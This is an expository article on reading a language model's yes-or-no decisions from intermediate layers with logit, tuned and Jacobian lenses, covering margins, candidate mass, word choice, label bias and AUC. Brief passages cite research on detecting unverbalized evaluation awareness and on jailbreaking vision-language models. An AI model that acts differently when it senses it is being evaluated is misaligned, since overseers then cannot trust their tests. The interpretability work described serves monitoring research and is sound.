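# Reading a language model's decisions from its intermediate layers with a restricted output vocabulary

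## How an intermediate state is turned into word scores

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce each token, the model runs the text so far through a series of processing steps called layers, and researchers can record the vectors of numbers at every layer. If the prompt is a yes-or-no question, they can check which answer scores higher at an intermediate layer, before the model has written anything. They convert the layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then compare only the scores of a few tokens chosen in advance, such as "yes" and "no". A method for this conversion is called a lens. The choice of lens matters because a vector from the middle of the network has no built-in translation into words, and the three main lenses estimate different things.

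### One prompt, from input to output

Take the prompt "Is a whale a mammal? Answer yes or no. Answer:". The model first cuts it into a dozen or so tokens and looks up a vector for each. In the largest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 entries. The vectors then pass through 48 layers. A layer does not replace the vector at a position; it computes an update and adds it:

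h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state, the vector at one token position at layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is what that layer computes. Researchers also call this running sum the residual stream. Part of each update comes from attention, which copies information only from earlier positions to later ones. The last position, the colon after "Answer", is therefore the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. Its hidden state encodes little more than that the token is a colon at the first layer, but by the final layer it determines what the model will write next.

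Two operations turn the top vector into a prediction. A final normalization, N, rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The unembedding matrix, W_U, has one row per token, and the dot product of that row with the normalized vector is the token's raw score, or logit:

z = W_U N(h_final)

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if "yes" had a logit of 14 and "no" a logit of 11, "yes" would be about 20 times as probable as "no" (e³ ≈ 20), whatever the other tokens' logits were.

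The hidden states at all layers have the same length, so a researcher can apply N and W_U to any of them and obtain a full set of logits. Experiments are needed to determine whether those logits are meaningful.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried exactly this on GPT-2 and found that the results often made sense. The formula for the logit lens is the output formula with an intermediate state put in:

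logit lens: W_U N(h_ℓ)

In GPT-2, the top-ranked tokens were typically nonsense in the earliest layers, then words of the right grammatical kind, then good guesses. The eventual answer was often near the top by the middle of the network. But when the correct next token was a rare word that had appeared earlier in the prompt ("plasma"), it reached the top rank only in the very last layers.

Applying W_U to intermediate states is not guaranteed to work, because a network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer without losing information, and W_U could not then decode them. Nostalgebraist pointed to two features of training that discourage such rotations. Each layer adds to its input, so leaving the coordinates alone is the easiest thing to learn. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

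Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) made the approximation precise in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Every later layer only adds to the vector, so the model's true output logits are W_U N(h_ℓ + the sum of all later updates). The logit lens sets that sum to zero, as if the remaining layers added nothing.

This assumption is mild near the top of the stack, but it often fails lower down, and in some models it fails at almost every layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on the example that Belrose and colleagues show. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. They traced these failures to several causes. The updates from later layers may have a nonzero mean, which the network can come to rely on as a constant but the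 logit lens leaves out. A few coordinates have very large variance at some layers but not at others. Even with those coordinates removed, the correlations among the rest drift with depth and often change sharply at the final layer, so the lens applies W_U to a vector in a format that W_U was not trained on.

The resulting errors are partly systematic. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the model's own average probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size from one family, differed by 0.0068 bits. If a lens gives one of the words "yes" and "no" too much probability on all text, a readout that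 compares the two will be biased towards that word on every question.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed to correct the format before applying the output operations. Their tuned lens adds an affine map, that is, a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ, with a separate pair for each layer:

tuned lens: W_U N(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

They trained each pair to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's own final distribution, for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The training target is the model's prediction, right or wrong, so training needs no labelled answers. The tuned lens removed most of the systematic bias and came much closer to the final output than the logit lens did at the same depth. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by retraining LLaMA, with a loss of at most 0.3 bits per byte on one corpus and no significant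 loss on another.

The tuned lens estimates the model's final prediction from the state at layer ℓ, which is the wrong quantity for some purposes. Its training rewards the use of any feature of the hidden state that correlates with the eventual output, including features that later layers have yet to turn into an answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found this in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a question required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the network's depth onward, crowding out the intermediate step, Mars.

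They also found that in the first third of the network, the trained matrix A_ℓ barely changed the intermediate state, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant b_ℓ. Because b_ℓ is the same for every prompt, the better fit in those layers reflects which tokens are common in general and is no reason to trust a reading of the particular question.

### The Jacobian lens

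The third method, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, also places a matrix in front of the output operations, but obtains it from derivatives instead of training. Suppose a researcher nudges the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t very slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state at position t and, through attention, at every later position t′. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and the matrix of proportions is the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th final coordinate per unit of change in the j-th intermediate one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average of these matrices:

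J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) over prompts, source positions t, and target positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens: W_U N(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The standard version for Sonnet 4.5 averages over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens. In practice, it takes the derivatives at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens to the readings. Averaging over only ten sequences was enough for it to beat the other two lenses on the paper's tests, and other ways of choosing the fitting text did not meaningfully improve it.

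Each token has its own direction at each layer, which is its row of the product W_U J_ℓ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the direction for token t as J_ℓᵀ u_t, where u_t is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, with the linear part of the final normalization folded into the matrix. A token's score is the dot product of its direction with the hidden state, up to a scale factor that varies with that state. A researcher interested in two words needs only two such vectors per layer.

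A high J-lens score for a word means that adding a little more of what the hidden state contains would, on average over many texts, make the model more likely to produce that word now or later. The score differs from a forecast of the next token in two ways. It averages over later target positions too, so a word can score highly even if it would make no sense as the next one. It also averages over unrelated texts, which dilutes any effect specific to the present context.

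*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public assessment that Anthropic invited, illustrates the point with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Studies of factual recall indicate that models look up facts about Jordan, including basketball, at the token "Jordan". The word "basketball" is unlikely to follow "Jordan" directly, so a next-token prediction at that position would miss it, but a lens that includes effects on later tokens can pick it up. Gurnee and colleagues found the same separation when they told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", the top J-lens token over a range of layers was "orange", and it switched to the next piece of "crookedly" only in the final layers.

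The review also offers an explanation for why derivatives and trained maps give such different results. A trained map predicts what usually appears at the final layer from the hidden state, so it includes associations that later layers will compute. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger that later computation, so it stays closer to what the state already contains.

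The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, with a larger KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and they have evidence to support that view for their purpose. They built six sets of prompts in which the model had to compute a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer, and counted how often each lens ranked that word near the top at some layer. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them, multi-step factual questions and word association, and larger on the other four. The tuned lens came last.

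For a yes-or-no prompt, the difference between disposition and forecast is smaller but still exists. The token after the final colon is the answer, so a reading taken at the colon that anticipates the output still shows the answer the model is about to give. But a high score for "no" at that position may not reflect a judgement, because the prompt contains the words "yes" and "no", and a model can be disposed to mention a word because it has just appeared.

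### The layers where the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues place the useful range in Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and looked for where several statistics changed together. Below the range, the scores have no pronounced peaks and the top tokens look like noise. Inside it, the scores peak sharply on a few tokens, and the top token tends to stay the same from one position to the next. Above it, the J-lens predicts the next token, and its readings agree with those of the other two lenses.

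Most of these statistics come from the J-lens itself, so the lower boundary could reflect the lens rather than the model. The researchers also ran an experiment that used no lens. They blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and recorded the resulting hidden states. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of depth, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them, which indicates that something in the model does change at that depth. The researchers acknowledge that earlier layers may still hold content that could be put into words but that an average derivative across so many layers fails to recover. A blank reading at 20% of depth is therefore weak evidence that the model has formed no judgement there.

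The logit lens is useful over fewer layers than the J-lens. In Sonnet 4.5, it starts to show useful intermediate words at around 60% of the model's depth, and its readings become more similar to the J-lens's in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues still call it quite useful in practice, and it needs no fitting.

### What the average derivative estimates

An average of derivatives taken at many different points is not obviously a good description of the network at any one of them. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when it is. Let f(h) be the function that takes a hidden state to the average of the final states at the same and later positions. A single Jacobian is the best linear description of f in the immediate neighbourhood of one h. For one linear rule covering all hidden states, the standard choice is least squares, whose slope is

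B = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Integration by parts shows that the average Jacobian equals minus the average of f(h) times the gradient of the log-density of h. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, that gradient is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and the expression becomes exactly B. The J-lens matrix is then the best linear predictor of present and future final states.

Actual hidden states depart from this in two ways. The function f is curved, so even the best linear rule leaves an error, and the distribution is not Gaussian, so the average Jacobian differs from B. Both errors, measured on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B, were smaller in layers closer to the output, which gives a mathematical reason for the noise in early layers. Yan and colleagues also report a combined figure, but it deserves less weight than its two parts because it adds a squared error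 in outputs to a squared error in slopes, which have different units. They describe the work as in progress.

Their theorem is slightly at odds with the review's contrast between derivatives and regression, since the two give the same result when hidden states are Gaussian. The J-lens and the tuned lens must then behave differently because of the non-Gaussian shape of real hidden states, the tuned lens's narrower target (the next token only), or its constant term, which the J-lens formula lacks. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

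Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for every pair of source and target positions and found that a small minority of pairs dominates the average. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to its near neighbours, and the rest involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. When they rebuilt the lens from only the largest 20% of pairs, the average number of layer-and-position cells with the intended intermediate word in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1. A lens built only from a position's effect on itself scored 17.1, and one built only from effects on later positions scored 15.0. These results suggest that most of the signal is available without effects on later positions. According to the review's interpretation of Gurnee and colleagues' own comparisons, however, later tokens account for most of the J-lens's lead over the logit lens. Both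 conclusions may be right, since the models and scoring rules differ.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) treats each Jacobian as a sum of directions, some common to all contexts and some specific to one, and analyses which of them remain after averaging. These are directions along which a disturbance grows through the layers or persists over tokens, and whose orientation stays the same across token distances and contexts. For a yes-or-no reading, this suggests that the J-lens will favour a general-purpose representation of "yes" and lose one that the model uses only for a particular kind of question. According to the same analysis, this preference may be weak, especially near the output.

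### Replications

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports the fullest independent test, which the reviewer ran with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens, skipping the first four tokens of each because the vectors there are unusually large. They replicated the core phenomenon, in that intermediate words appeared in the readings and instructions to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect. Of the six prompt sets, the multilingual and spelling-error ones replicated, the multi-step factual questions were inconclusive, and poetry and arithmetic failed. Scores on the sixth, word association, were poor, but the reviewer counts it as a success because relevant words still ranked well above others. The useful range of layers also had less distinct edges than in Sonnet 4.5 and looked more like two or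 three overlapping bands. The reviewer suggests that a weaker model or errors in the new test sets may explain the failures. The 38-to-92% range describes one model, and researchers working on another have to find the range again.

A smaller amateur test on GPT-2 compared the J-lens with the logit lens by the rank each gave to the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in the medium version (355 million). Refitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 left the result essentially unchanged. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, which suggests that the oversized vectors the Qwen team had avoided were partly responsible, but the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

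Much of this is compatible with the original findings. Agreement with the next token is the measure on which Gurnee and colleagues report the J-lens to be worst, and the GPT-2 test did not look for intermediate words. Belrose and colleagues also note that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, which leaves little room for a correction to improve on it. The models tested are tiny by current standards, and nobody has established how small a model can be before the J-lens stops working. These explanations do not easily explain why the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, where its use of later positions ought to have helped. Until someone repeats the test on models of intermediate size, it is sensible to run the logit lens alongside the J-lens on any new model, since this takes almost no extra compute.

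### Linear probes

The main alternative to a lens is a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled hidden states, for example states labelled as coming from true or false statements. It computes a weighted sum of the state's entries plus a constant, with weights learned from the labels rather than taken from the model's output vocabulary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that probes and lenses both mainly reveal what a researcher can decode from a hidden state, and that neither establishes that the model goes on to use it.

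## What restricting the vocabulary changes, in theory

A lens that compares only two words is a linear classifier of the hidden state, like a linear probe, but its weights come from two rows of the unembedding matrix, which the model's training has fixed. Most of the strengths and weaknesses of a restricted vocabulary follow from this.

### From two probabilities to one margin

Let z_yes and z_no be the logits that a lens gives the two words at some layer. Over the full vocabulary, the probability of "Yes" is

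p_yes = e^(z_yes) / Σ_t e^(z_t)

where the sum runs over every token t. To restrict the vocabulary, a researcher discards all the other tokens and rescales the two remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Both have the same denominator, so it cancels:

q = p_yes / (p_yes + p_no) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = z_yes − z_no

The difference m is the margin. The function that turns it into q is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when the margin is zero and approaches 0 or 1 as the margin becomes large in either direction. Since each logit is the dot product of the token's unembedding row w and the normalized state s, the margin is

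m = (w_yes − w_no) · s

This is the projection of s onto the direction w_yes − w_no, multiplied by that vector's length. A flat boundary separates the states that give "Yes" from those that give "No".

For the Jacobian lens in models that use root-mean-square normalization, the token scores that Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) derive in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* give the margin

m = d · h_ℓ / r, where d = J_ℓᵀ Γ (w_yes − w_no)

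Here r is the positive number that the normalization divides the vector by, and Γ is the diagonal matrix of the normalization's learned weights. Dividing by r cannot change which word scores higher, but r varies between prompts, so equal margins on two prompts can come from different amounts of d in the hidden state. If the normalization or the lens adds a constant vector, as the tuned lens does, that constant can also shift the margin towards the same word on every prompt.

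Because the direction is fixed, a readout can miss information that the state contains. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B early in its training. After "The keys to the cabinet", the incorrect "is" scores higher than "are" when the model's hidden state is read with the two words' unembedding rows from that point in training, but the correct "are" scores higher when the same state is read with their rows from the end of training. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, also early in training, a probe identified the subject as singular or plural with 93% accuracy, while the margin between the two verb forms was at chance. A margin near zero shows only that the state does not separate the answers along this one direction.

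### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and a lens gives "Yes" a logit of 2.5, "No" 1.8 and "the" 7. The other two rows of the table show what happens if the logits of both answer words rise by 3, or if the logit of "the" falls to 0.

| Case | Yes | No | the | Full probability of Yes | Full probability of No | Restricted probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 1.8 | 7 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.67 |
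| Yes and No raised by 3 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 7 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| "the" lowered to 0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The preference between the two answers is the same in every row, with a margin of 0.7, so the restricted probability is constant. The full probability of "Yes", however, ranges from about 1% to 63%.

This property is useful in the middle of a network, where the leading tokens often have nothing to do with the answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that common tokens dominate the top ranks of tuned-lens readings in early layers. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, had models label news articles as real or fake by choosing the letter A or B, and found that the top token in middle layers was often an ordinary word. If the probability of "Yes" over the full vocabulary rises from one layer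 to the next, the cause may simply be that such words have become less likely. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) uses the difference between two logits because it is less sensitive to changes across layers in how spread out the model's probabilities are.

Probabilities over the full vocabulary can also hide a change. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) traces the probability of a target word through 28 layers, with and without an instruction to avoid it. All the curves stay near zero until layer 21, and the paper concludes that the conditions do not differ meaningfully before then. But a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand would look flat on such a graph, and it would add 4.6 to the target's margin over a comparison word whose probability stayed the same. The flat curves therefore don't show whether the instruction has an effect before layer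 21.

He and colleagues observed the cancellation in an actual model. They removed eight directions from the hidden state of an early Pythia-1B checkpoint as it completed text such as "Ryan and Adam went to the store. Ryan gave the pen to". The correct name's logit fell by 0.44 and the wrong name's by 0.45. Both names became less likely, but the average margin between them changed by only about 0.01.

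An influence does not cancel if it acts more strongly on one word than on the other, for example because one word is more common or appeared more recently in the prompt. The lengths of the two rows also matter, because a longer row produces larger logits from the same state. When they traced margins to individual features, He and colleagues therefore kept only answer pairs whose rows differed in length by a factor of at most about 1.65.

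### Candidate mass

A restricted readout returns an answer for any hidden state, including one from a prompt that contains no question. A margin of 3 gives a restricted probability of 0.95 whether the two words together hold 90% of the full probability or a millionth of it. A report of the restricted probability should therefore include the candidate mass:

C = p_yes + p_no

The candidate mass C is 0.016, 0.25 and 0.95 in the table's three cases. Restricting the vocabulary separates how the model divides probability between the two answers (q) from the total probability it gives them (C). Since p_yes = qC and p_no = (1 − q)C, q and C together contain the same information as the two full probabilities, so information is lost only when C is left out.

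Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) introduced this quantity for multiple-choice questions in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, where they call it probability mass on answer choices. They wanted to know when words outside the list could change the result. Suppose that "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 might all belong to synonyms of "puddle", but adding it would bring "puddle" only to 0.45. In general, the leading choice stays ahead if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two choices. With only two candidates, this means the leading word must have more than half of the full probability. Only the last case in the table meets this condition.

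Few readings from middle layers are likely to pass this test. A reading that fails may still be correct, but a longer list of words could reverse it.

The prompt has a large effect on candidate mass. Wiegreffe and colleagues increased it by listing the answer choices in the prompt and adding as few as one worked example. With two examples, alternative wordings could have changed at most 5% of predictions on each of three datasets for models trained to follow instructions. More mass did not reliably improve accuracy. In OPT 30B and the GPT-3 model curie, listing the choices raised the mass but substantially lowered accuracy. A high candidate mass shows that the model is about to answer in the expected words, whether or not the answer is correct.

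Candidate mass also depends on the lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the tuned lens gives common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does, while the logit lens gives them far too little in early layers. The two lenses can therefore give different candidate mass at the same layer for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Candidate mass is even harder to interpret under the Jacobian lens, because that lens also scores words the model may produce later.

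Even at the final layer, a large margin between two words does not show that either is the model's top prediction. He and colleagues measured how often the correct word beat the wrong one in the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, and how often it ranked first in the whole vocabulary. One task asked for the verb after phrases such as "The author that admires the senators", where "likes" is correct and "like" is wrong. The correct form beat the wrong one in 75% of 1,200 cases but never ranked first. On several other tasks, including antonyms and English–French translation, the correct word won every comparison but never ranked first. For capital cities, it won every comparison and ranked first 96% of the time.

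A successful comparison can mean little, as one control task shows. The prompts were lists of random nouns, and the "correct" continuation was always "the" rather than a comma. The model ranked "the" higher in 98% of cases, although the nouns carried no information about the answer. A constant bias toward one word looks like accuracy when that word is always the right one, so a test set needs positive and negative cases in known proportions.

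### Choosing the words

Much of what researchers know about choosing answer words comes from work on a model's final output, where they call the words that stand for the classes verbalizers. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) identified the central difficulty, which is that a model divides its probability among all the strings that express one idea, even strings that differ only in capitalization, while the researcher's list usually contains just one. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the list offers "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, because "U.S. of A." is a rare way of writing the name.

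The same competition affects "yes" and "no". Some of the probability of an affirmative answer goes to "Yeah", "True" or "Correct", and some of that of a negative answer goes to "Not" or "False". If the listed words capture a fraction a of the affirmative probability and a fraction b of the negative, the margin shifts by ln(a/b). This shift biases the readout unless a and b are equal, and the bias may change with the layer or the type of question.

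Capitalization and spacing need attention first, because tokenizers commonly assign separate tokens to "yes", "Yes" and the versions of each with a leading space. After "Answer:", a model would normally continue with the version that includes the space, so He and colleagues used single-token answers with a leading space. A readout that uses the version without the space compares two tokens that the model is unlikely to produce at that position, and a low candidate mass is a sign of this mistake.

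The list may also have to cover more than one language. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a J-lens to look for signs that Qwen3-8B represents a statement as false. Since the lens returned both English and Chinese words, the list contains 15 English terms, such as "untrue" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese ones taken from the model's own reasoning. The score is the number of these words among the top ten tokens, averaged over the response. An advantage over a margin, which always favours one side, is that the count can be zero if the state contains nothing related to falsity. However, unrelated words lower the count when they displace listed words from the top ten.

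Results can depend heavily on these choices. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares two ways of scoring words under the same J-lens to predict whether a model will later emit a certain marker. Over four benchmarks, a readout that the paper labels as Anthropic's reached a median AUC of 0.531, barely better than guessing, while a difference between scores on an extended word list reached 0.717. On ordinary user conversations, the two methods reached 0.676 and 0.821, respectively. The researchers might have concluded that the lens detected almost nothing if they had tried only the first method.

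With so many possible word lists, researchers can easily search for the one that gives the best result. In a fair test, they choose the words before looking at the labels, or use separate data to choose them.

### Combining several words

Once each side has several words, the researcher has to reduce their scores to one number. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, take the highest logit on each side. Their sets of words stand for compliance and caution, A and B, and the margin is

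m = max over A of z_t − max over B of z_t

Another method adds the probabilities on each side and takes the logarithm of their ratio:

m = ln Σ_A e^(z_t) − ln Σ_B e^(z_t)

This summed margin is the natural choice for comparing the total probability of two meanings. It corresponds to the ideal that Wiegreffe and colleagues define, which compares whole groups of synonyms, though they point out that researchers rarely know every member of a group. Another option is to average the probabilities or the logits.

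The methods can disagree sharply, as two invented cases show. In the first, three affirmative variants and the only negative word each have a logit of 4. In the second, the affirmative variants have logits of 5, 0 and −1, and the negative word again has 4.

| Method | Yes: 4, 4, 4; No: 4 | Yes: 5, 0, −1; No: 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0 | 1.00 |
| Summed probability | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Mean probability | 0 | −0.09 |
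| Mean logit | 0 | −2.67 |

In the column with equal logits, the summed margin is ln 3, or about 1.1, which corresponds to a restricted probability of 0.75 for "yes". "Yes" leads only because it has three listed variants and the other answer has one. In the other column, averaging the logits turns a clear lead for "yes" into a large deficit because two of its variants are unlikely in this context.

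Taking the maximum avoids both problems here, but it still favours longer lists when scores are noisy. If the scores are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the highest of three exceeds a single score by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Using lists of equal length, with matching variants on both sides, removes most of this advantage under any method.

The mean logit's one theoretical advantage is that it keeps the readout linear, with a single direction equal to the average "yes" row minus the average "no" row. Under the maximum, the direction changes whenever a different variant has the highest logit, and the summed margin mixes the directions in proportions that depend on the prompt. A researcher who plans to remove or add the direction later may therefore prefer the mean, provided that all the variants are plausible in context.

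### Concepts that span several tokens

Some answers span several tokens. A common solution is to score only the first token, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* does for its longer target words. This works only if no other candidate starts with the same token, so it fails for "black hole" and "black coffee". In a task that reverses the sentiment of a text, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) treats first-token accuracy as uninformative, because both positive and negative outputs can start with almost any token.

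A researcher can score a multi-token phrase at a model's output by multiplying the probability of its first token by the probability of each later token given those before it. This requires feeding the phrase into the model, because the later probabilities come from hidden states at later positions. A single intermediate state gives only the first of these probabilities. Adding or averaging the tokens' directions does not help much, because "black hole" and "hole black" would then have the same direction.

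Gong and colleagues offer a way around this called Concept Lens. It first generates candidate phrases by taking high-ranking tokens from an ordinary lens as possible openings and having the model complete them, with the original prompt as context. It then places each candidate in a fixed text containing an instruction to remember the concept, followed by an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." The hidden states over that sentence retain traces of the concept. The method subtracts the usual background at each position, averages the remainder with preset weights, and converts the result to the layer under study. A candidate scores highly if the direction of this result matches that of the original hidden state.

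The scoring idea was tested on 500 words that are normally single tokens by splitting each into two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". Across five models, the derived direction was closest to the original word's J-lens direction in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases. The average of the two fragments' directions was closest to it in 23% to 67% of cases.

Finding hidden concepts in real prompts was harder. On 2,400 sentences that referred to an intermediate concept only through clues, Concept Lens placed the concept in the top ten at some layer in 36.6% of cases with the J-lens and 54.5% with the related R-lens. Template Lens, which uses a prepared list of concepts, did so in 21.7%. Most failures came from the proposal stage. Adding the correct concept to the candidates brought it into the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and lens. These higher figures are more relevant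 to a restricted readout, because the researcher supplies its candidates. They are still generous, because success at any one of many layers counts, and a place in the top ten is not enough to choose between two rival phrases.

### Label bias and how to correct it

A readout may favour one word on every prompt, which is called label bias. Some of this bias comes from the lens, as in the systematic errors of the logit lens, and some comes from the model. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied the bias that comes from the model, mainly in GPT-3. Given a few labelled examples followed by a new case, GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, close to its end, or common in the training text. After three film reviews labelled positive and then one labelled negative, a small GPT-3 model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. In a balanced task with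 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

The result was usually a simple shift. For one prompt, the model rated so many reviews as positive that the default cut-off of 0.5 produced frequent errors, but a cut-off of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. That cut-off corresponds to a margin of 0.75 instead of zero. With that much bias towards "Yes", the margin of 0.7 in the worked example would count as a weak "No".

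To estimate the shift without labels, Zhao and colleagues replaced the case to be judged with a string that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They then divided each label's probability by its probability on the empty case. For a two-word readout this amounts to a subtraction:

corrected margin = m − m_empty

Here m_empty is 0.48. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. When reading layer by layer, the researcher has to measure m_empty at each layer, because a lens's bias varies with depth.

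An empty case is not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examined tasks in which the model compares two texts. If both texts are "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards saying that one follows from the other. Subtracting that lean introduces a new bias. Using random words instead of "N/A" did not solve the problem. The same problem could affect any prompt that presents a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct.

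Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the bias from the real cases, by averaging the scores over a batch of unlabelled inputs and subtracting the average. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) use the median in a similar way for logit-lens readings at every layer. With two labels, they count a case as correct if the right label's probability exceeds its median over the dataset. Such corrections assume that the researcher knows roughly how common each answer is. A median cut-off assigns half of the cases to each answer, so if 80% of the true answers were "yes", even a perfect ranking would score only 70%. If the proportions are known, the researcher can use a different quantile, here the 20th percentile of the margin. None of these methods can correct a single prompt in isolation.

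Davide and Collovà use a matched control for each prompt. They change a few words so that a risky request becomes safe, compute the margin for both versions, and subtract one from the other. This cancels any bias from the shared wording. A negative result means that the state leaned more towards caution on the risky version than on the safe one, though it may still have favoured compliance on both. Singh and colleagues avoid part of the problem by randomly assigning "real" and "fake" to the letters A and B, so that a general preference for A does not always favour the same answer.

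Related corrections adjust for how common a word is. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* describes an optional adjustment that subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of each word's background frequency from its logit. Holtzman and colleagues had earlier proposed dividing an answer's probability by its probability after a short generic phrase such as "the answer is:", which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. This improved results on most of their multiple-choice datasets but gave little or no gain on yes-or-no questions about a passage, where accuracy fell from 58.5% to 53.5% in the smallest GPT-3 model and rose from 62.5% to 64.0% in the largest. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that the method generally lowers accuracy in models that benefit from seeing the answer choices in the prompt. A typical yes-or-no prompt lists its choices,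 so this correction is a poor default for it.

### Why AUC needs no cut-off

The yes-or-no results of Holtzman and colleagues also show how accuracy can mislead. With the smallest GPT-3 model, a rule that scored each answer only by its general likelihood, without using the question, reached 62.2%, compared with the model's own 58.5%. The rule scored higher because it always gave the answer that was more common in the dataset.

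The AUC exposes such a rule. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half, so a constant score gets 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding the same amount to every margin leaves the AUC unchanged, whether that amount comes from a label bias, an empty-case correction or a longer word list whose variants move together. Converting margins to restricted probabilities doesn't change it either, because the sigmoid preserves order. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) uses the AUC for this reason when it compares versions of one judgement whose answers are Yes and No, or A and B.

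Ranking by full probability can give a different AUC from ranking by the margin. The cases in the worked example have equal margins but very different full probabilities of "Yes", so ranking by full probability would order them by candidate mass rather than by the choice between the answers.

A high AUC does not guarantee usable verdicts. If every positive case had a margin between 3 and 5 and every negative case a margin between 1 and 2, the AUC would be 1, yet a cut-off at zero would label everything "yes". Classifying an individual prompt still requires a cut-off set on other data. The AUC is also guaranteed to be unaffected by a bias only when that bias is the same for all cases. If a test mixes prompt formats that shift the margin by different amounts, the shifts can change the order of cases from different formats and make the AUC for the mixture lower than the AUC within any one format.

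## Accuracy layer by layer on questions with known answers

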